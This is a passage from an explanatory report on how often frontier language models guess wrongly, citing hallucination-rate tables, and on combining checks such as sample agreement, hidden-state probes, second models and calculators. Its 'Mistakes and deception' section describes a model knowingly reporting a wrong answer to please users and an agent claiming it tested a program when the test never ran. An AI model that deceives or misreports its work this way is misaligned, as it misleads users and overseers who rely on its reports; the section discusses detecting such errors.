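$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

A rate of 50% means that half of the responses that were not correct were wrong answers. It does not mean that half of all answers were wrong. The October figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November ones from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

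| Model | Report | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | October 2026 | 4% |

Frontier models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess, and a newer model isn't always more cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. More reasoning may not help either, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

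A model can guess often and still be accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the benchmark with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12% of questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly).

The benchmark can also test selective answering, in which the model itself decides when to answer. Excluding partial answers, about 13% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. But Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and Carbon only 58%. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

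These results cover factual recall and do not measure how often a model makes a confident mistake in a long chain of reasoning. They record whether the model attempted an answer, but not how certain it sounded or how high its token probabilities were. Frontier models still often answer wrongly when they could admit ignorance, but the results don't show whether an uncertainty score would have caught those errors.

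The rates can change quickly between models. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An operator who switched from Sol to Astra would need new calibration data, even though the change was an improvement.

### Mistakes and deception

A low uncertainty score doesn't indicate whether a wrong answer is an honest error or deliberate deception. In an honest error, the model's processing leads it to 80 and it reports 80. In deliberate deception, the model's processing leads it to the correct answer, 75, but it reports 80, for example because its training has rewarded answers that please the user.

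Token probability can be close to 1 in both cases, and if the model deceives consistently, repeated samples will agree. Its stated confidence may be part of the deception, so asking for a percentage won't show which case it is.

Developers evaluate deception separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". A deceptive report also need not contain difficult reasoning. An agent might write that it tested a program when a missing file prevented the test from running.

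Checking the claim itself works for both mistakes and deception. A calculator returns 75 whether the model miscalculated or lied, and a log of the agent's actions shows whether the test ran. More reasoning is less reliable. It may help a model find an honest mistake, but it gives a deceptive model no reason to change its answer.

### Combining checks

A second check is valuable if it catches errors that the first one misses. In the invented example, suppose it flags 60% of the errors that passed the first check and 5% of the right answers. The error rate among accepted answers then falls from 10.4% to 4.6%, and the system accepts 757 answers instead of 848. If the second check shares the first one's weakness and flags only 10% of the remaining confident errors, the rate falls only to 9.2%.

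The most promising combinations use checks that fail for different reasons:

| Check | When it is likely to miss a confident error |
|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | The samples repeat the same mistake |
| Hidden-state probe | The error differs from those in its training data |
| Second model | Both models have learned the same mistake |
| Calculation or formal proof | The mistake is in the translation of the question |
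| Human reviewer | The reasoning leaves out a necessary step |

Phillips and colleagues provide direct evidence for combining agreement with a probe. Their probe reads the model's hidden state after the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. These are the results on trivia questions, with the rank correlation between the two scores in the last column:

| Model | Probe, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Correlation |
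|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.51 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.750 | 0.823 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |

The scores are moderately correlated, so they often flag different answers as risky. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. The probe gave those answers different scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones. A simple formula that combined entropy with the probe's score generally gave lower error rates among accepted answers than entropy alone, and it came closer to the chosen targets.

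The improvement was not reliable for semantic entropy on the hardest set of medical questions. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. The probe reads only the question, so it can estimate whether the model is likely to fail but can't respond to a false step in a particular reasoning chain. A probe that reads the chain would be better suited to catching confident wrong steps. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a second model's hidden states can add information about repeated errors.

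Using a second model only for its answer protects less when the two models share mistakes, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did on the financial questions. A calculator or formal checker is more independent. For the price problem, a program can evaluate 80 × 1.25 × 0.75 while a person checks that the expression matches the question. The program can't make the cancelling error, and the person has only one line to check instead of a persuasive argument. If the model writes 80 × (1 + 0.25 − 0.25), the program won't detect the mistake, but the person has a good chance of noticing that the second change uses the wrong starting price.

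An operator still needs to calibrate the combined checks on new data. Phillips and colleagues trained their combined formula on the same examples as the probe, which they say makes it slightly too optimistic. Multiplying the checks' separate error rates can't replace this calibration, because it assumes that the checks miss errors independently.
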